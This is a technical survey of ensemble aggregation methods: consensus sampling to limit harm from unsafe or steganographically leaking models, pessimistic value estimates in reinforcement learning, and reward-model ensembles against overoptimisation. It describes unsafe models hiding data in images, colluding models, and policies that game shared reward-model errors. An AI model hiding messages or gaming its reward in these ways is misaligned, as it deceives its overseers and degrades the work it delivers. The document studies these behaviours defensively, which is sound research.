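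The delivery van example shows the effect of s with three models. With each model's scores again rescaled to add up to 1, the chances in one round are:

| Result of one round | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 4% | 27% | 36% |
| Edge out | 22% | 29% | 32% |
| Wait | 12% | 12% | 33% |
| No output | 62% | 32% | 0% |

Raising s never lowers an output's chance of being returned in a round, so the algorithm abstains less often but gives more weight to outputs to which some models assign low probability.

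### A guarantee relative to the safest models

Let U be any set of unsafe outputs, and call the probability that a model produces something in U its risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that

```
P(output in U)  ≤  R × (average risk of the s models with the lowest risk)
```

This is because, for any s models, the mean of the s smallest probabilities of y is at most the mean of those models' probabilities of y. Summing over the outputs in U shows that the risk in one round is at most the average risk of those s models. Over R rounds, the total risk is at most R times that average. This holds for every U, so nobody has to define what counts as unsafe.

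If output 2 in the two-model example is harmful, the lowest risk is 0.1 and the limit for three rounds is 0.3. The true risk is 0.784 × 0.25, or 0.196. The factor R is loose because later rounds happen only if earlier ones fail. If Z is the probability that a round succeeds, the exact factor is (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, which is 1.96 here and never exceeds 1/Z.

The guarantee is most useful for harms that safe models almost never cause. If the s safest models have an average risk of one in a million, 20 rounds raise it to at most one in 50,000. If their average risk is 5%, the factor R gives a useless limit of 100%, but the factor 1/Z still gives a limit of 10% when Z = 0.5.

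Kalai and colleagues also prove that any sampler that always answers has a worst-case factor of at least 1/Z. Only sampling in proportion to the mean of the s smallest probabilities achieves this bound. With s = 1, the rescaled minimum is therefore a minimax solution to the problem of making no output much more likely than any one model makes it. Neyman and Roughgarden's maximin argument led to the geometric mean instead because it concerned accuracy, where the mistake to avoid is giving the true outcome too little probability.

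The number of rounds, R, also limits how much a hidden message can reveal. The algorithm behaves as if the safe models had drawn R outputs in advance and the unsafe models could influence only which output it returned or whether it abstained. That leaves R + 1 possibilities, or log₂(R + 1) bits. Three rounds allow two bits per answer, so leaking a 67-bit number would take at least 34 answers. The limit applies to each answer, so leaks can add up over repeated use.

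### Sampling is different from choosing the highest minimum

On the rescaled van scores, the minimum rule for plans always chooses edging out, which has the highest minimum. (Without rescaling, it chooses waiting.) When consensus sampling with s = 1 does not abstain, it chooses edging out 59% of the time, waiting 31% and overtaking 10%. For a car, the 10% chance of overtaking is a needless risk, because the planner could have chosen a plan with a higher minimum.

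Choosing the text output with the highest minimum probability can be much more dangerous than sampling. Suppose two identical models write one harmful reply 1% of the time and divide the remaining 99% evenly among 1,000 harmless replies. Each harmless reply has a probability just under 0.1%, so the harmful reply has the highest minimum and the minimum rule returns it every time. Consensus sampling returns it 1% of the time. Unlike the minimum rule, consensus sampling has a guarantee that limits the total probability of all unsafe outputs.

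### Abstention and overlap

The algorithm abstains if all R rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R. When s = 1, the probability that a round fails equals the probability that Cohen and colleagues' imitator would ask a person for help.

When s is 1, a single unsafe model can force permanent abstention by giving zero probability to every output the others might produce. A majority of safe models prevents this if they overlap enough. Suppose two of three models are safe and s is 2. The overlap Δ of the safe models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. For each output, the second-lowest of the three probabilities is at least the lower of the two safe ones, whatever probability the third model assigns, so Z is at least Δ/2. With Δ = 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for ten rounds and 1% for 44.

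For larger ensembles with a safe majority, Z is at least Δ/s, where Δ is the largest overlap within any group of k − s + 1 safe models. The risk guarantee requires no overlap, because an algorithm that always abstains is perfectly safe, but overlap determines whether the algorithm is also useful.

Safe models can have very little overlap on long texts. Suppose one model uses a particular punctuation style 60% of the time and another uses it 40% of the time. Their overlap for one choice is 0.8. For 100 independent choices it falls to about 0.04, and for 1,000 it is below two in a billion. If each model instead continues whichever style the text began with, the overlap stays at 0.8. Kalai and colleagues hope that good language models adapt this way, but they acknowledge that Vyas, Kakade and Barak (*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, 2023) found little overlap even between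 models trained by the same method.

Short, tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas should overlap more. Kalai and colleagues also suggest letting several large models give brief hints to one small model, which then writes the answer each time. Multiplying the acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1, makes abstention much rarer but raises the limit on risk by the same factor.

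The paper's image experiment shows the algorithm working when overlap is high. Two sources used an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, in the ordinary way, and a third used the same generator to hide a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned no such pictures in 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of trials with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

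These abstention rates are close to what the formula predicts. The two ordinary sources had identical distributions and the third gave zero probability to every picture but its own, so Z was almost exactly one half and the expected rates are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The experiment confirms the arithmetic on real image probabilities, but only in the easiest case, where the safe sources overlap completely. With only 30 trials, the results are also compatible with a risk of up to 12%.

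### Language models that word things differently

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on language models in *Defense via Consensus*. They fine-tuned copies of one model to classify users' requests and to answer medical questions. They trained some copies on harmful medical advice and others on sound advice. The algorithm combined four copies, with s = 1 and up to 20 rounds.

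The algorithm returned 321 to 326 of 360 answers on the classification task, whose answers had a fixed format. On the medical questions, it returned one or two of 80 replies. None was harmful, but so few replies provide almost no evidence about safety. With one harmful copy and s = 3, it returned 78 replies, of which one was harmful. Most of the gain in usefulness therefore came from assuming more safe models, an assumption the designer has to justify.

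In another test, a harmless difference in wording caused abstention. Two models had learned to end every reply with a joke, as the researchers wanted, but one began its replies with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests, even with up to 64 rounds per request, because each model gave almost no probability to the other's complete replies.

Narang and colleagues reduce this problem by combining the models one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, they take the lowest probability that any model gives each possible next token, rescale these minimums to add up to 1, and draw the next token from the resulting distribution. In the joke experiment, this version ended 305 of 320 replies with a joke and produced neither unwanted opening. It could drop the disputed first word without discarding the rest of the reply.

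They also tried a rule that compares each model with the original model from which all the copies came. If every copy has raised a token's probability, the rule uses the smallest increase, and if every copy has lowered it, the smallest decrease. If they disagree about the direction, it returns to the original probability. A third rule, called a quorum, uses the third-highest of the four probabilities. The table gives the number of harmful replies out of 80:

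| Harmful copies among the four | Minimum | Smallest shared change | Quorum of three | Averaging the models' weights | Training on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| 2 | 13 | 4 | 13 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 13 | 3 | 36 | 29 | 34 |

Taking the minimum was no better than averaging the models' weights when one copy was harmful, but it did much better when three were. These weights are the numbers inside the networks, so the experiment does not directly compare the minimum with an average of the models' probabilities. Narang and colleagues do explain why averaging probabilities would offer less protection. If one of two models raises a token's probability from 1% to 16% and the other leaves it at 1%, then before rescaling the arithmetic mean is 8.5%, the geometric mean is 4%, and the minimum is still 1%.

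Rescaling probably explains why the minimum still let through some harmful advice. If the models favour different good replies, little shared probability is left, and rescaling can make an unlikely harmful token quite likely. The rule based on shared changes did better because it falls back on the original model, which gave harmful advice in only one of 80 replies. This rule would be a poor choice if the original model were unsafe.

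Combining the models token by token also weakens the guarantee for the whole reply. If the minimum probabilities add up to 0.95 at each step, a 100-token reply can be up to (1/0.95)¹⁰⁰, or about 170, times as likely as under the model that gives it the lowest probability. Consensus sampling with s = 1 limits this factor to R.

The quorum also helps when one model lacks a useful behaviour. When only three of four models had learned to add a joke, the minimum produced no jokes in 128 replies and the quorum produced 104. But a quorum of three also accepts harmful behaviour that three models share, as the medical results show.

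Even the token version has trouble when models word the same thing differently. When one model introduced its joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum kept only five of 128 jokes. Narang and colleagues then used a separate language model to compare the meanings of short continuations, and raised the probability of tokens that began similar ones. This recovered 111 jokes, but matching two labels is much easier than deciding whether two long answers mean the same thing.

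If the designer knows which model is safe, a token-by-token method can limit how far the whole text diverges from that model. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a strong model that may reproduce copyrighted books with a weaker, safe one trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the method stays as close as possible to the strong model while limiting the KL divergence from the safe one. The resulting distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions, and the divergences at each step add up to at most a chosen budget. The method closed up to 75% of the measured gap in copying between the two models. Its guarantee depends on one trusted model, whereas consensus sampling requires only that enough of the models be safe.

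### Replacing abstention with an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always gives an answer instead of abstaining. After R rejections, it keeps the s rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all R if R < s. For each of these, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the output with the largest sum.

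In the example with two models and three rounds, s is 1, so the method returns the rejected output with the highest acceptance probability. This is output 3 only if all three draws were output 3, which happens with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. The user always gets an answer, but the method sometimes returns an output that ordinary consensus sampling would never accept. (The method assumes a safe majority, which two models with one unsafe do not provide.)

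The new limit on risk is

```
P(output in U)  ≤  R × (average risk of the s safest models)  +  (1 − Z)^R × ρ
```

where ρ is the probability that the method selects an unsafe output after R rejections. The paper argues that the extra term becomes negligible as R grows. That requires enough overlap. If Z is 0.001, 17 rounds fail 98% of the time, so nearly every answer comes from the final selection and the guarantee says little about it.

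The final selection can favor unsafe outputs from a model that assigns them very high probability. In the image experiment, an ordinary picture has a tiny probability under every model, whereas the picture with the hidden number has probability 1 under the source that made it. With two rounds and s = 2, the method would keep both rejected pictures and favor the one with the hidden number. It would return such a picture about 22% of the time, compared with about 4% for four rounds, mainly because all four rounds fail only 6% of the time.

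*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* tests the method on simulated ensembles. The researchers built the safe models' probabilities from the outputs of real language models and altered them to simulate unsafe ones. The table shows where the answers came from, in per cent of requests:

| Situation | Method | Safe model | Unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Consensus sampling | 20.4 | 7.8 | 71.8 |
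| Safe majority | Reliable version | 82.9 | 17.1 | 0 |
| Unsafe models cooperate | Consensus sampling | 1.5 | 15.6 | 83.0 |
| Unsafe models cooperate | Reliable version | 67.9 | 32.1 | 0 |

The paper describes the change in the "safe model" column as a large gain in safety, but that description counts every abstention as a failure. The number of answers from unsafe models roughly doubled, although the share of answers that came from safe models also rose, from 72% to 83% with a safe majority and from 9% to 68% when the unsafe models cooperated. Which method is better therefore depends on what happens after an abstention. Abstaining is safer if a person takes over, but the reliable version may protect users better if they would otherwise turn to a single unchecked model.

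An answer's source is also an imperfect measure of its safety. An unsafe model can produce a harmless output that the safe models would also have produced, and consensus sampling should accept it.

### Hidden probabilities and shared errors

Both methods need the probability of any output under every model, including outputs that another model wrote. Many commercial services don't provide this. Narang and colleagues tried the token-level minimum on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, which returns only the five most likely next tokens, and on Kimi K2.6, which returns up to 20. On questions about favourite animals, the method abstained 31% of the time with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 22% with Kimi K2.6, because the lists of tokens being compared often had none in common. The probability of an answer is also hard to compute for models that reason before answering, because it is a sum over every line of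 reasoning that could lead to that answer.

Agreement cannot reveal an error that all the models share. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), language models gave the same first answer to 59% of a set of medical exam questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that when four models from different families agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of mathematics problems but only 70% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge. These studies compare final answers, not probabilities, but consensus sampling has the same problem. If every model gives a harmful output a probability of 10%, the algorithm has no basis for rejecting it.

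Designers can sometimes arrange for models to have different faults. Vyas and colleagues' copyright method, which is close to consensus sampling with s = 1, trains models on separate parts of the data. If a copyrighted book appears in only one part, the other model has never seen it and is unlikely to reproduce a long passage by chance. Taking the minimum then makes copying unlikely in the combined output too. However, *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) shows that this method gives no guarantee against many prompts, or against a single prompt that contains the book's uncopyrightable ideas.

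## The minimum applied to predicted returns and rewards

A planner can also use each model to predict how well a plan will turn out, instead of how likely an expert would be to follow it. The usual measure is the return, which is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, with later rewards discounted. The maximin guarantee then applies to the outcome itself, as it does in robust control. Differences in scale are often less of a problem than with densities, because models that learn to predict the same rewards use the same units. The main difficulty is that the planner searches for high scores, and prediction errors can make a plan's score too high.

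### Why the winning plan is usually overrated

Suppose that every candidate plan has a true return of zero, and that each model's estimate for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average. But the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and that score is likely to contain a large positive error. The table gives the average score of the chosen plan, which is also its average overestimate:

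| Plans compared | One model | Mean of four models | Minimum of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | −0.64 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.01 |

Searching over more plans increases the overestimate. Averaging four models halves the errors and therefore the overestimate. Taking the minimum lowers a plan's score by about one standard deviation on average. This cancels the overestimate almost exactly when there are ten plans, but it is too large a correction for two plans and too small for 1,000.

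Overestimation doesn't affect the choice here, because all the plans are equally good. It does when the models predict some plans' returns more accurately than others. Suppose a familiar plan is known to return 10, and ten unfamiliar plans each return 9 but have the same prediction errors as before. A planner with one model picks an unfamiliar plan 82% of the time. Using the mean of four models reduces this to 21%, and using the minimum reduces it to 0.6%. However, the minimum does worse than the mean when the unfamiliar plan is the better one. If there is a single unfamiliar plan and it returns 11, a planner using the mean fails to pick it about 2% of the time, and one using the minimum fails to pick it half the time.

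Overestimates can also accumulate during learning. Many agents learn a value function, which estimates the return from a state onwards, and train it partly on its own output. The training target for one state is the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the following state. Suppose picking the best-looking action adds 0.1 to each of those estimates, and the discount factor is 0.99. The bias B then settles where B = 0.99 (B + 0.1), which gives B = 9.9, about a hundred times the error added at each step.

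### Pessimism in reinforcement learning

In 2016, Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced EPOpt, which trained a policy in simulators with varied physical settings and updated it using only the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. This applies conditional value at risk (CVaR) to a set of models. In 2018, Scott Fujimoto and colleagues countered the accumulating overestimation bias by training two value networks and using the lower of the two estimates in every training target.

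Many later methods take a minimum over a larger ensemble or a random subset of one, or subtract a penalty for disagreement (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient TDMPC*). Some apply this pessimism to the targets that train the value function, some to the policy, and some to the planner's choice of action. Recent experiments suggest that where a method applies pessimism matters as much as which aggregation operator it uses.

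### When one mistake ends the episode

*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes a planner for simulated robots. A diffusion model, which generates samples by removing noise step by step, proposes sequences of actions. Five learned dynamics models then each predict the states that a sequence would lead to, and a learned reward function r and value function V turn these states into a predicted return. Under dynamics model i, a sequence of H actions scores

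```
J_i = r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + ... + γ^(H−1) r(s_(H−1), a_(H−1)) + γ^H V(s_H)
```

where the states after s₀ are model i's predictions.

By default, the planner acts on the highest of the five returns, so it tries any sequence that looks good under at least one model. This optimism is deliberate, because it leads the robot to explore. For training targets, the planner uses the median of the five.

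These defaults worked badly on Ant-v4, in which a four-legged robot learns to run and an unstable state ends the episode. Small prediction errors grew over the planned sequence and led the robot into unstable states. The researchers then used the minimum for training targets and the median for acting, and the return improved substantially. Because they changed both rules together, we can't tell how much each change contributed. The comparison also doesn't include the arithmetic mean.

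An experiment on Walker2d, a two-legged robot whose episodes can also end early, separated the effects of caution in training and in acting. The full system, which used the minimum for training and the median for acting, had a return of 5,546. A less cautious rule for the training targets reduced this to 3,567, a drop of nearly four standard errors. A more cautious rule for acting reduced it only to 5,238, a drop of about one standard error. Caution therefore helped in training but had no visible benefit in acting. For tasks that cannot end early, such as HalfCheetah, the researchers kept the optimistic defaults.

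Overestimates are harmful when a fall ends the episode, because the robot loses all later rewards. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step and has 500 steps left. A faster gait earns 1.05 per step but has a 1% risk of a fall at each step. Its expected return is about 104, compared with 500 for the safe gait. If the model leaves out the risk of falling, the faster gait's predicted return is 525, and the planner chooses it.

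### Averaging over models of the world

Evers and colleagues' planner, EfficientTDMPC, takes the arithmetic mean of eight estimates of each action sequence's return, one for each pairing of its four dynamics networks with its two value networks. On five tasks, adding two, four or eight dynamics networks to an existing planner raised its average performance during training by 10%, 22% and 33%, respectively.

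They also measured overestimation directly. From each of 512 stored states on four tasks, they planned once with a single pair of networks and once with the average over all eight pairs. They then carried out the planned actions in the simulator and used the learned value networks to estimate the return after that. The plans chosen with a single pair had very high predicted returns but much lower returns in the simulator, often lower than if the robot had followed its existing policy. The plans chosen with the average had lower predicted returns, which were closer to those in the simulator. The mean had therefore removed much of the overestimation that the minimum is meant to prevent.

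EfficientTDMPC can also subtract a penalty for disagreement, equal to β times the estimated standard error of the mean. With eight estimates, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √8, so the chosen setting, β = 10, subtracts about 3.5 standard deviations. The lowest of eight numbers can't be more than about 2.6 standard deviations below their mean, so the penalised score is lower than the minimum whenever the estimates differ.

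Evers and colleagues apply the penalty only when they plan again from stored states to produce new training targets for the policy. Across eight tasks, the penalty helped only where episodes could end early. Applying it during acting as well did not improve results on four tasks with a simulated humanoid robot.

A likely reason is that a robot that acts on an overrated plan observes the poor result and can update its models. The robot never carries out the plans made from stored states, so errors in those plans can persist and the policy can learn them. This supports optimism only where mistakes do little harm, as when a simulated robot falls, and not where they could injure someone, as when a car hits a cyclist.

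### Learning without new data

In offline reinforcement learning, the case for pessimism is stronger because the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot test its plans. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses a rule between the minimum and the mean. At each training iteration, it samples ten dynamics models from a larger pool, keeps the five that predict the lowest value for an action, and takes a weighted average of those five predictions. The weights are those of the entropy-penalised adversary from robust control, which favour low values more strongly when the penalty λ is small. Suppose the ten predictions are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, and so on up to 2.8. The mean is 1.9 and the minimum is 1.0. With λ = 0.33, the rule gives about 1.19, which is much closer to the minimum than to the mean.

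On 18 standard datasets for simulated robots, where 100 is the score of an expert policy, the method averaged 91.0, compared with 88.2 for the next best method. Using one model from the pessimistic five instead of a weighted average lowered the score on all 12 datasets tested, by 11 points on average. This result favours combining several models, but it does not quite test the minimum, because the simpler version does not necessarily pick the lowest prediction.

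Lin and colleagues also varied how many models they sampled and how many they kept. The averages over three datasets that mix moderate and expert behaviour are:

| Models sampled | Lowest predictions kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 117.3 |
| 10 | 8 | 115.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 112.8 |
| 12 | 5 | 109.1 |
| 10 | 4 | 106.3 |

The best setting discards no models, but it still gives low predictions more weight. Sampling more models or keeping fewer makes the rule more pessimistic, and both lowered the score. These datasets contain many good examples, so the agent needs less caution than it would with poor data.

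### Reward models for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the learned score is a judgement of quality. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually modelled as

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(r(A) − r(B)) ))
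```

where r is the reward. Developers then use the reward in one of two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Either way, the optimisation can favour answers that the reward model overrates. If it goes too far, the reward keeps rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

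Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine several reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose three reward models score two answers as follows, with λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Three rewards | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 2.8, −1.0 | **1.60** | −1.00 | −0.09 |
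| B | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.00 | **0.80** | **0.99** |

The mean picks A, and the two cautious rules pick B because one model gives A a very low reward.

Taking the minimum requires the models' rewards to have a common zero point, which training does not provide. The preference formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to all of a model's rewards for one question does not change its predictions. Like a difference in scale between density models, such a constant can change which answer has the highest minimum, but not which has the highest mean. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

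### A large search with noisy labels

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, on those labels. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five reward models that started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data with different random seeds. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters.

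The experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles scored about 30% higher than single models according to the large judge, and about 75% higher with flipped labels. With flipped labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising the variance did not.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. With flipped labels, the variance between the reward models' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the language model was trained on their mean, but by only about 20% with the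 variance penalty. Training on the mean led the language model towards answers that only some of the reward models rated highly.

### Human preferences and a smaller search

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them build ensembles of five whose members differed either in the pretraining seed or only in the fine-tuning seed.

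The table gives results for best-of-n sampling, with 64 candidate summaries or 32 candidate assistant replies. Each figure is the percentage of prompts for which a larger reward model preferred the selected answer to an ordinary answer from the same language model.

| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
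| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 84.1 |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Assistant replies | 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| Assistant replies | 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 77.6 |
| Assistant replies | 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 79.2 |

The mean did better than the minimum in every row but the first. For assistant replies, taking the minimum erased the whole gain from using different pretraining seeds, and at the largest size it did worse than the mean over fine-tuning seeds. The minimum still did better than a single model in every case.

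The two studies probably disagree about the mean partly because their searches differed in size. With independent normal errors, the highest of 64 errors is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above zero, and the highest of 12,500 is about 3.9. Flipped labels also make the errors larger. A larger search and larger errors both increase the overestimate that remains after averaging, so the minimum has more to correct. This explanation also fits the one case in which Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum slightly better, which involved the smallest and least accurate reward models for summaries.

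### When every reward model approves the same bad answer

The main objection to all these rules is that the members of an ensemble can share an error. Let r*(y) be the true reward of an answer y, b(y) an error that all the models share, and e_k(y) the error specific to model k. Then

```
r_k(y) = r*(y) + b(y) + e_k(y)

min over k of r_k(y) = r*(y) + b(y) + min over k of e_k(y)
```

An error shared by all the models remains in full in the minimum. It also remains in the mean, and it does not affect the variance across the models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of AI judges, whose disagreement can reveal only the errors specific to individual judges.

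Eisenstein and colleagues found five such errors after reinforcement learning. In the human preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies were lists. An assistant trained on the mean of five reward models with different pretraining seeds wrote lists in about half of its replies. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passages they copied from the source. In another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. All five reward models gave higher rewards for these changes, so taking the minimum reward would not have prevented them.

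Subtracting the standard deviation didn't solve the problem either. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the weight of the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 with the smallest reward models on the summary task. The larger reward model's average score for the summaries fell from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model in training, from −0.34 to −0.82 with the mean over pretraining seeds, and from −0.25 to −0.96 with the mean minus one standard deviation. Both ensemble methods made the drop smaller, but subtracting the standard deviation did no better than the mean alone at the lower penalty.

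Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse how strongly such errors affect a language model. If training maximises the reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the original model, the best possible result is

```
π(y)  ∝  π_base(y) × exp( r(y) / λ )
```

where π_base(y) is the original probability of the answer. An error in the reward therefore has an exponential effect on the answer's probability. Suppose λ is 0.1 and one of five reward models overrates an answer by 0.5, while the other four are exactly right. The mean is then too high by 0.1, which makes the answer 2.7 times as likely, relative to other answers, as it should be. The minimum removes the error completely. If all five overrate the answer by 0.5, it becomes about 150 times as likely as it should be under either rule.

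Their theorem on ensembles concerns the mean. As the number of independently trained reward models n grows, the true quality of the resulting language model approaches the quality that optimising the average reward model would produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models. This limit is the best achievable result if the average reward model is right. But if the reward models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the language model closer to the result of optimising that bias.

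Experiments in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) gave similar results. They trained a language model on school mathematics problems, with rewards based on other models' judgements of its solutions instead of on the correct answers. The reward rose more smoothly with several evaluators than with one, but in both cases, with enough training, it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had apparently learned to produce kinds of wrong solution that all the evaluators accepted.

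### How much correlation costs

Models can also share part of their error without sharing all of it. Suppose each of m scorers has an error with the same variance, and any two errors have a correlation of η. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of their best combination, which implies that the m scorers are worth only

```
m / ( 1 + η (m − 1) )
```

independent ones. With η = 0.5, five scorers are worth about 1.7 independent scorers and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them can be worth more than 2, because the limit is 1/η.

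Knowing the correlation between each pair of models is not enough to predict how well the minimum works. The rule selects a bad answer over a good one only if every model overrates the bad answer or some model underrates the good one, so it matters how often all the models fail together. Suppose each of three judges wrongly approves half of all bad answers, and every pair of judges is uncorrelated. All three might never approve the same bad answer, with exactly two approving three quarters of the bad answers and none approving the rest. Or all three might approve a quarter of the bad answers, with exactly one approving each of the rest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites a 2026 result that pairwise correlations cannot identify how often all the models fail at once.

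### Making the models more different

One reply to the objection is to build ensembles whose members have less in common. The best evidence for this comes from Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment with pretraining seeds. They used reward models with 3 billion parameters to select the best of 64 summaries, then scored the selected summaries with other reward models. The selecting models gave their own choices an average score of 2.88, compared with 2.63 from models with the same pretraining and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. The overestimate measured by models with the same pretraining was therefore less than half of that measured by models with different pretraining. The true overestimate could be larger still, since all the models learned from the same human preferences.

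Two reward models with the same pretraining also selected the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for models with different pretraining. The mean over pretraining seeds had a higher win rate than the mean over fine-tuning seeds in all six comparisons. But pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, and the five shared errors remained. A new seed changes a model's starting parameters and the sample of text it is trained on, but not the kind of text or the preferences it learns from.

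More diverse data might remove some of these shared errors, but there is less evidence for this. In a 2022 experiment described by Eisenstein and colleagues, Yuntao Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data and optimised a language model for one of them. Both reward models gave the language model higher scores as training went on, but their scores diverged as the language model moved further from its starting point. Different data can therefore reveal some overestimation. However, the two reward models had the same pretraining, and both halves of the data came from the same collection of human judgements, so habits common to all the judges would still affect both models.

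Dividing the data among an ensemble's members also makes each reward model less accurate, because it has less data to train on, so Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset. Their experiments and those of Eisenstein and colleagues therefore do not test whether diverse preference data would make the minimum more reliable.

Saving computation can also reduce diversity, because the more parameters ensemble members share, the more likely they are to make the same errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews alternatives that take less computation than separate reward models. One keeps a single large network and adds several small output layers, and another adds small sets of trainable parameters throughout a shared network. In a comparison of the two, the second was more effective against reward hacking. A third approach averages the parameters of models trained under different conditions into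 one model, which saves computation but leaves no separate scores from which to take a minimum. EfficientTDMPC also saves computation, by having its four dynamics networks share the network that processes observations.

Another option is to measure an answer's distance from the training data as well as the ensemble's disagreement, as Eisenstein and colleagues recommend. They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but poorly far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Measuring distance could have flagged the lists, because half of the replies had a format that was rare in the preference data, even though every reward model scored it highly. But it would also flag answers that are unusual because they are unusually good.
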